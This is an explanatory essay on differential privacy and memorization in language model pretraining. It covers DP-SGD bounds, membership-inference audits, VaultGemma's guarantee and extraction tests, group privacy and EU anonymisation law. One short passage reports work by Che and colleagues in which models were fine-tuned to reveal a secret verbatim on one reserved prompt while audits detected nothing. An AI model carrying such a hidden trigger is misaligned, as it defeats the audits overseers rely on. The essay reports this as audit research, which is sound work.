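- The loss is convex. Roughly, it is shaped like a single bowl, with no separate valleys.
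- The loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes at no more than a rate β as the weights change. The learning rate can be at most 2/β.
- No record's gradient is longer than L.
- The developer releases only the final model and keeps every earlier checkpoint secret.

Changing record number t then changes the distribution of final models by a Rényi divergence of at most

α × 2L² / (σ² × (n + 1 − t))

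Rényi divergence measures the difference between two distributions, and α (greater than 1) sets how much weight it gives to rare outcomes. The bound's denominator contains n + 1 − t, the number of steps from the record's own step through the end of training, so the first record's bound is 1/n of the last record's.

If two runs differ only in record t, that record's step can move their weights at most 2ηL apart. Both runs use the same data afterwards, and on a smooth convex loss, identical gradient steps never push the weights further apart. The noise at each remaining step can therefore hide part of the original gap. Because the privacy loss from hiding a gap grows with the square of its size, hiding it in m equal parts gives m × (1/m)² = 1/m of the loss from hiding it all at once.

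The bound converts to the usual ε. If the divergence is at most αρ for every α, the best choice of α gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The table applies this to a pass over 10,000 records with σ = L and δ = one in a million.

| Record | Steps from its own to the end | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.11 |
| 5,001st | 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 9,901st | 100 | 0.02 | 1.07 |
| 10,000th | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |

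Without the theorem, every record would have an ε of 12.5, but with it the first record has very strong protection and the last has almost none. Moving a record from the middle to the beginning hardly helps, while moving one from the end to 100 steps earlier helps a lot.

Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest ending the pass with public data. In the example, if the last 99 records were public, the worst ε for a private record would be 1.07. This guarantee holds even if everyone knows the order. Standard DP-SGD relies on keeping the random choice of batches secret, so a developer who fixes the order loses the privacy that secrecy provides.

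The result applies to the final weights but not to an average of the weights over the run. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the weights stay fixed for a number of steps, and then every later step resets them to zero plus fresh noise. The final weights reveal nothing about the early data, but the average still includes the early weights.

Making more than one pass also weakens the advantage of being in the first batch. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) gives a divergence bound for several passes in the same order, but only for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is everywhere at least some fixed positive amount. In one plotted example with 25 batches per pass, the bound for the last batch is about 42 times as large as the bound for the first after one pass, but only about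 six times as large after many passes. The first batch still comes early in the final pass, but the earlier passes add the same amount to every batch's bound.

Later work strengthened this result for convex losses. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proves that the protection of early records improves exponentially with the number of later steps if the loss is strongly convex. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that for smooth convex losses, the total privacy loss eventually stops growing if the weights have to stay within a bounded region.

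### What goes wrong without convexity

The loss of a language model is not convex. It has many valleys, and training can move two nearly identical sets of weights apart if they start on opposite sides of a ridge. A small difference early in training can therefore determine which valley the model ends up in.

Jagielski and colleagues built a simple example with k-means, a method that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. The data are numbers in three clusters, centred at −1, 0.03 and 1, but k-means is allowed only two groups. It starts with ten points from each outer cluster. In half the cases it also gets one outlier from the middle cluster, at −0.01. It then receives 100 new points from each cluster.

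The middle cluster is slightly closer to the right-hand cluster and normally joins it. The outlier is slightly closer to the left-hand cluster, so when it is present, it pulls the left group's centre towards the middle, and the middle cluster tends to join the left group instead. The 300 later points do not undo this. Over 200 trials, someone who looked only at the final groups could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present.

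The researchers chose the data to produce this effect, and k-means adds no noise. The example therefore proves that a non-convex method can preserve one early record's influence indefinitely, but it does not show whether noise would remove it.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that, for a specially designed non-convex loss, an attacker who sees only the final model from DP-SGD can identify a target record as reliably as one who sees every checkpoint. Annamalai left the algorithm unchanged but designed the loss so that the weights store a running total of the evidence about whether the record is in the data. At each step, the gradient function reads the total from the current weights and adds the latest evidence to it in the next weights. In experiments, the leakage matched the maximum that the standard privacy calculation allows.

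This counterexample rules out any theorem that hiding the checkpoints gives extra protection for every loss function. But it uses a loss designed to store evidence about one record, which nobody would use to train a language model, so a theorem about more ordinary losses remains possible.

Cebere and colleagues studied the case closest to early placement, in which a record affects only the first step and up to 24 noisy steps follow. They let the attacker design the loss. In their construction, the direction of each later step depends on which side of a threshold the weights are on, so the record's small first push can influence every later step.

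The later steps gave the record no extra protection when batches were large relative to the noise. With small batches, leakage fell at first but then levelled off above zero. In the convex case, ε keeps falling towards zero, roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of steps.

Pretraining batches are large, often a thousand sequences or more. Unless the noise were also very large, later training steps would probably give a language model no extra protection in the worst case. That case requires the gradients of all the other records to together preserve one record's trace, though, and Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real record could steer them so effectively. Still, the finding means that a developer can't assume protection from later steps without proving something about the model's actual loss.

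### Guarantees for non-convex losses

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove under weaker conditions that the total privacy loss stops growing after enough steps, even for a non-convex loss function. Training must add noise and keep the weights within a bounded region. The gradient must also be Hölder continuous, meaning that it does not change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Annamalai's construction does not contradict this result because its gradient is not Hölder continuous.

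Their method also helps to explain why early position is worth less without convexity. If the gradient changes at no more than a rate β, one step can stretch the gap between two runs by a factor of up to c = 1 + ηβ. For a record that training uses once, followed by m other steps, their lemmas give a divergence bound equal to the last record's bound multiplied by

1 / (1 + c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c⁻²ᵐ)

With c = 1, this is 1/(m + 1), which matches Feldman and colleagues' result. With any larger c, it can't fall below 1 − 1/c². If each step can stretch the gap by 10% (c = 1.1), the earliest record's bound stays above 17% of the last record's, however long training continues. If each step can double the gap (c = 2), it stays above 75%. The actual leakage may be smaller than the proof can guarantee.

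Chien and Li do not claim that neural networks meet their conditions in general. They estimated the relevant constant only for a small two-layer network, and they expect it to be large for neural networks. Clipping, which DP-SGD needs, can make the gradient less regular. Their bound also improves on the standard calculation only after enough training. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) reviews this area, and its two main lines of analysis still assume either strong convexity or steps that never increase the gap.

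Another approach avoids assumptions about the loss. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start from a finished model and guarantee that it forgets chosen training data. They first shrink the weights, if necessary, to a total length of at most C₀. Then they train for T steps on other data, clipping each gradient to length C₁ and adding noise to the weights. Clipping limits how far each step can push two runs apart, whatever the shape of the loss. They note that the same training without noise gives no formal guarantee.

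This comes close to what a developer who puts sensitive data first would want, but the noise is a serious problem for large models. In the basic version, each step adds noise to every weight with variance

σ² = 9 × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where γ is the learning rate. The expression in brackets is the greatest length the weights could reach without noise. Over T steps, the variances add up to Tσ², so T cancels out of the first part of the formula and extra steps do not reduce the total noise. For a model with a billion weights, ε = 8 and δ = one in a million, the accumulated noise on each weight would be at least 44,000 times the weight's typical size. The method works in the paper's experiments, and a more precise formula in its appendix needs less noise. But the noise would have to shrink by a factor of many thousands before a billion-parameter language model could survive it.

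### Forgetting through unknown data

Ordinary training does have one source of randomness, the choice of data. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this alone can cause forgetting in the program that estimates an average. They start two runs from the same point and give one the example v and the other its opposite, −v. Each run then continues for k steps on fresh random data from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The Rényi divergence between the two distributions of results is at most

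(2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The last factor measures how large v is compared with the spread of the data. If the data are single numbers and v is three standard deviations from zero, this factor equals 9. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.0018α, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.32 at δ = one in a million. The bound grows with the square of v, so unusual examples take longer to forget, as they did in the researchers' experiments with image classifiers.

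The same program never forgets if the attacker knows the data. In the random version, the later examples act as added noise because the attacker doesn't know them. A developer can't rely on this for differential privacy, which assumes that the attacker may know every record except one. A real attacker may also know a lot of a language model's training data, since much of it comes from public web pages.

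The theorem also requires independent examples from a Gaussian distribution, which nobody can verify for a real dataset, so Jagielski and colleagues call it "not operational". Web text is not Gaussian, and a language model's loss is far more complicated than the squared distance in this problem. The theorem offers a plausible explanation of why models forget in practice, but a developer can't use it to calculate an ε for a document.

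### Converting an attack into ε

Experiments can still provide a lower bound on ε. The definition limits a membership test's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Jagielski and colleagues applied this to an image classifier that had trained ten times on some extra images. Ten passes over the other data later, 65% of the images that their test flagged had been in training. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so the ratio of true to false positives was 65 to 35. Ignoring δ, this gives

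ε ≥ ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

The figure of ε = 0.6 describes only how well this attack worked on these images. Forgetting did not give them a guarantee of ε = 0.6, because the classifier was trained without calibrated noise. The replay argument therefore applies, and the classifier has no finite ε.

A better attack on the same model can raise the number. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, the refined score that raised the true-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8% at 1% false positives also raises the lower bound on ε from about 1.3 to about 2.2. (Both bounds are rough, because they ignore sampling error and come from many documents in one training run.)

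The number of trials also limits the result. Suppose a perfect attack is tested on 1,000 non-members. The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.3%, so the lower bound on ε can't exceed ln(1/0.003), or about 5.8. An audit of this size would report about the same value for a model with an ε of 10 as for one with no protection.

Weak attacks have already led researchers to overestimate how much hiding checkpoints protects training data. In earlier audits, researchers planted a mislabelled image in the training data and measured the final model's loss on it. They found much less leakage than the theory allows, which suggested that keeping the checkpoints secret protected the data. Cebere and colleagues replaced the image with a gradient of the maximum permitted length, concentrated on a single weight. When they inserted it at every step, the leakage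 from the final model alone matched the theoretical maximum.

Che and colleagues found a more extreme failure in language models with over a billion parameters. They fine-tuned models to reveal a secret verbatim in response to one reserved prompt, while audits based on the model's loss detected no leak. Hiding a leak this way requires someone who controls the training and wants to hide the secret, because ordinary training on the secret would also make the model better at predicting it. No audit they tried detected every leak they planted.

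## Pretraining with a formal guarantee

A developer who wants a provable privacy guarantee for pretraining currently has to add noise throughout the run. Google did this for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token training sequence.

With ε = 2, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of other sequences can catch at most 7.4% of the training sequences (e² × 1%). That limit is only slightly below the 8.8% of documents that the best score caught in the OLMo 2 twin experiment, on a model trained without noise. The guarantee matters more for text that is unusually easy to detect, like the StackExchange posts in that experiment, because it holds for every sequence.

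### Noise and batch size

Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, an earlier model family trained without DP-SGD. The mixture contains 13 trillion tokens, mostly from English web pages, code and scientific articles. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, over 120 times as many tokens as each update of OLMo 2 7B.

The batches are so large because of the noise. Suppose clipping limits each sequence's gradient to length 1. VaultGemma's noise then has a standard deviation of 0.614 in every coordinate, and over a billion weights it forms a vector of length about 19,400 (0.614 × √10⁹). The gradients in a batch of 1,024 sequences could add up to a length of at most 1,024, far less than the noise. In a batch of 518,000, whatever the gradients have in common adds up to a vector about 500 times as long, while the noise stays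 the same.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to plan such a run in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model size, the number of updates, and the *noise-batch ratio*, which is the noise divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma, this ratio is 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Privacy software can calculate the ratio required for a given ε, dataset and batch size, so a developer can compare thousands of possible runs without training them.

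For the same amount of computation, the best model size is much smaller with differential privacy than without it. With 10²² operations, it is about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for ordinary training. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 training tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 is typical for ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, in roughly four passes over its data. By the 20-token rule, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

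Adding computation eventually stops improving the model. A larger batch spreads the noise over more sequences, but it also uses each sequence more often, which weakens the guarantee unless the developer adds more noise. Past a certain batch size, the two effects nearly cancel. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving noticeably beyond about 10²⁰ operations, using a model of 114 million parameters. To reduce the loss further, the developer then needs data from more people or a weaker guarantee.

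McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a billion-parameter model with an ε of about 10 could take data from a billion people and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma has a lower ε partly because its guarantee covers sequences instead of people, and its 13 trillion tokens of training data form nearly 13 billion sequences. Google refined the scaling laws for this run and predicted the final loss to within 1%.

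### What the guarantee costs

The table gives benchmark scores, in percent, from the VaultGemma report. Google's *vaultgemma-1b*, the model card, lists the same scores for VaultGemma.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
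| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and beats VaultGemma on HellaSwag and PIQA. But the comparison with Gemma 3 overstates how much noise reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe. The fair comparison would be with a copy of VaultGemma trained without noise, which Google has not published.

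The large gap on TriviaQA suggests that noise especially harms factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the checker accepted 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those from Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles postdate its training.

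In another experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained from scratch on invented facts, some of which occurred 900 times. With ε of 13 or lower, it learned none of them. This threshold shouldn't be applied to VaultGemma, because the experiment's training set apparently consisted of a few hundred short statements, too few to average out much noise. But the result does show why it is hard to protect private data without losing useful facts. A witness's address and a useful fact about a rare disease may each occur in only one or two sequences, and the noise hides both.

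VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released model pretrained with differential privacy. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) describe it that way in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only pretraining run it names. Companies may have pretrained larger models with differential privacy without announcing them.

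Better training algorithms may not close the gap quickly. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) compared four algorithms on a 30-million-parameter language model. The newer Muon algorithm beat plain gradient descent by 0.9 nats without noise. When noise was added and each algorithm used its best batch size, all four were within 0.25 nats of each other.

### Testing VaultGemma for memorization

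Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. Google found no copies, even when it counted approximate ones with up to 10% of the tokens wrong. The ordinary Gemma models all reproduced some text in this test. With no copies in a million random samples, the true rate could still be up to about three in a million (with 95% confidence), which would be some 38,000 of VaultGemma's 13 billion sequences.

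Random samples also contain few of the texts that a model is most likely to memorize. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi targeted such texts by testing about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, the public corpus used for Pythia. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

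The test had no matched controls, and outsiders can't check whether these passages were in Google's data, so part of the 7.6% may be predictable text. But guessing can't explain how VaultGemma, given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (a string of 40 random-looking characters), produced the second half correctly.

Diwan and colleagues also asked for the contact details of people with common first names. The output matched a real person in two of 200 attempts, but because the names are common, these matches could easily be coincidences.

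All of this is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

### Ten occurrences of one person's details

The definition of differential privacy gives a limit for several sequences too. Imagine removing them from the training data one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. For k sequences, the steps combine to

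Pr[outcome with all k] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[outcome with none] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This is called *group privacy*, and the table applies it to VaultGemma. The last two columns give the highest true-positive rate a membership test could have at a 1% false-positive rate, and the highest chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number in one attempt. Without the model, that chance is 1 in 10 billion.

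| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Detection limit | Limit for one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% | 1 in 160 million |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 1 in 390,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | none | 1 in 18 |

The formula no longer limits the membership test at three or more sequences, or the guess at twelve or more. These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far lower. A direct calculation from VaultGemma's noise and batch size would probably give a smaller ε for ten sequences, because they rarely land in the same batch. But the published guarantee alone gives very little protection to someone whose number is on ten web pages.

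A single web page can count as several sequences under the guarantee. Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times each, and each repeat counts separately. For a sensitive detail on such a page, ε could therefore be as high as 14. Long documents are also split into several sequences, so a court judgment that names a witness throughout exposes the witness in several of them.

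Adding more noise lowers ε, but a person's ε still grows with the number of sequences that contain their data. With ε = 0.2 per sequence, it would be 2 for someone whose data appears in ten sequences and 20 for someone whose data appears in 100. To protect a person equally however often their data appears, the developer has to treat all of that person's text as one record and clip its combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna say this would be the better choice where data clearly map to users, as messages sent from an account do.

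Web text doesn't come with a list linking each page to everyone mentioned on it. One news story may name a defendant, two witnesses and a judge, and would have to belong to all four people's records. The developer would also need to recognize the same person under a maiden name, a nickname or a username. The finished list would itself be a serious privacy risk.

### Private data in later fine-tuning

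VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining data. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted network identifiers, such as IP addresses and server names, in security records and fine-tuned several models on those records. The exposure score averaged 3.60 bits for VaultGemma and 3.49 for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B, compared with about 1 for guessing. Private pretraining therefore did not noticeably protect the data used in fine-tuning.

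Noor and colleagues found the same with planted email addresses and phone numbers. After fine-tuning without noise, VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the data. Clipping the gradients without adding noise barely changed this rate, but it raised the rate for Gemma 3 1B from 62% to 83%.

Attempts to extract details failed on all four models tested after fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 5. This is weak evidence for VaultGemma, because its accuracy on a three-way reasoning task fell to 32%, no better than guessing, and a model that learns almost nothing has little to leak. The result for Gemma 2 2B is more convincing, because that model still had an accuracy of 74%, down from 86%.

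The formal guarantee can't explain that result for the details that appear 50 times, because their group ε would be 250. For those details, the result is only a measurement of leakage.

The effects of other changes in training may also be mistaken for the effect of noise. In the experiments by Kapelinski and Kreutz, ordinary fine-tuning used about 2,400 updates and the private version about 300. Reducing the number of updates without adding noise lowered the exposure score about as much, on average, as the full private version did. Adding noise provided a formal guarantee but did not clearly lower the score further. Noor and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the batch size and number of passes the same in all their comparisons.

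### Combining noise with other measures

Most developers don't pretrain with noise, and rely on cheaper measures that support narrower claims.

| Measure | What the developer can claim | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering personal data | The model did not train on the details removed | Details the filter missed, and other copies |
| Deduplication | Repeated text has fewer occurrences | The remaining copy, and details repeated in different documents |
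| Skipping tokens | The model did not train to predict certain tokens in a passage | The other tokens, and differently worded copies |
| Early placement | Particular tests find less in the final model | Details that a better test finds or that occur again later |
| DP-SGD | One sequence has a limited effect on any outcome | People in many sequences, and data used in fine-tuning |

Filtering gives the strongest protection for any detail it catches, because a model can't memorize text it never trained on. It also complements the noise added during training, since each occurrence removed lowers k in the group-privacy formula. Google used both for VaultGemma, filtering certain personal information out of the training data. Newer filters, such as the open Privacy Filter that OpenAI released in April 2026, use a language model to find details that fixed patterns miss.

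Replacing identifiers with codes is an alternative when the text has to stay readable. Kapelinski and Kreutz used codes that only the holder of a secret key could link to the originals. The replacement lowered the original identifiers' exposure scores by 40 to 61% in ordinary fine-tuning, and the models barely memorized the codes.

Deduplication combines with noise for the same reason filtering does. If a phone number is in ten copies of one staff directory, deleting nine copies lowers the ε for that number from 20 to 2. But deduplication compares documents with each other, so adding one person's page can cause another's to be removed. VaultGemma's ε covers only training on the finished dataset, so it doesn't account for such effects.

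Training objectives that skip tokens are meant to stop a model from reciting long passages. The best known, the goldfish loss, leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the loss and skips the same ones whenever the same words come before them. When reproducing a passage, the model then has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

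Skipping tokens in the training objective suits books better than phone numbers. If the objective skips one token in four, the model still trains on seven or eight digits of a ten-digit number, and an attacker who gets those right has only 100 to 1,000 candidates left to try. If another page has different wording before the number, the objective may skip different digits there, so the model may train on some of the digits it missed on the first page. Skipping tokens does not improve the guarantee from DP-SGD, because that guarantee is calculated as if every gradient were as long as clipping allows.

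Placing data early in training can weaken the guarantee, because VaultGemma's low ε depends on keeping the random choice of batches secret. With the same noise, a sequence used once, in a batch the attacker knows, would have an ε of about 12.

### The legal test

European law does not require differential privacy, but regulators assess whether a model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that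 the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The result matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a broader draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. It updates the 2014 guidance on which the opinion had relied. Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody relevant can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but is not automatically considered personal. The same data can also be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what else they know and can do.

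The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* that the draft guidelines presume people will obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A developer might therefore argue that some attacks are unlikely because they are illegal. That argument seems weak for leaked passwords, which mainly interest criminals.

Measured leakage can count as evidence under this test. The opinion says developers can document resistance to state-of-the-art attacks, and showing that a likelihood is insignificant requires less than a mathematical proof. But the attacks have to be the ones people are likely to use. For a model with downloadable weights, these include fine-tuning it and comparing its checkpoints, both of which have recovered data that simpler tests missed. The opinion's summary sets no numerical threshold, so a developer can't know in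 advance whether an extraction rate of one in a million is low enough.

A small ε doesn't guarantee that a model passes the legal test either, because the test concerns people and VaultGemma's guarantee only covers sequences. Personal data under the GDPR also includes public facts, such as a politician's birthplace, and a model that has learned many of these will give them to anyone who asks. On a literal reading of the test, even VaultGemma would probably fail, and a useful general chatbot almost certainly would.

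Developers can train and operate models that are not anonymous if they have a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. When regulators weigh that interest against those rights, the EDPB allows them to consider measures that limit the effect on people. Lower measured leakage could therefore help a developer's case, even if it does not show that the model is anonymous.
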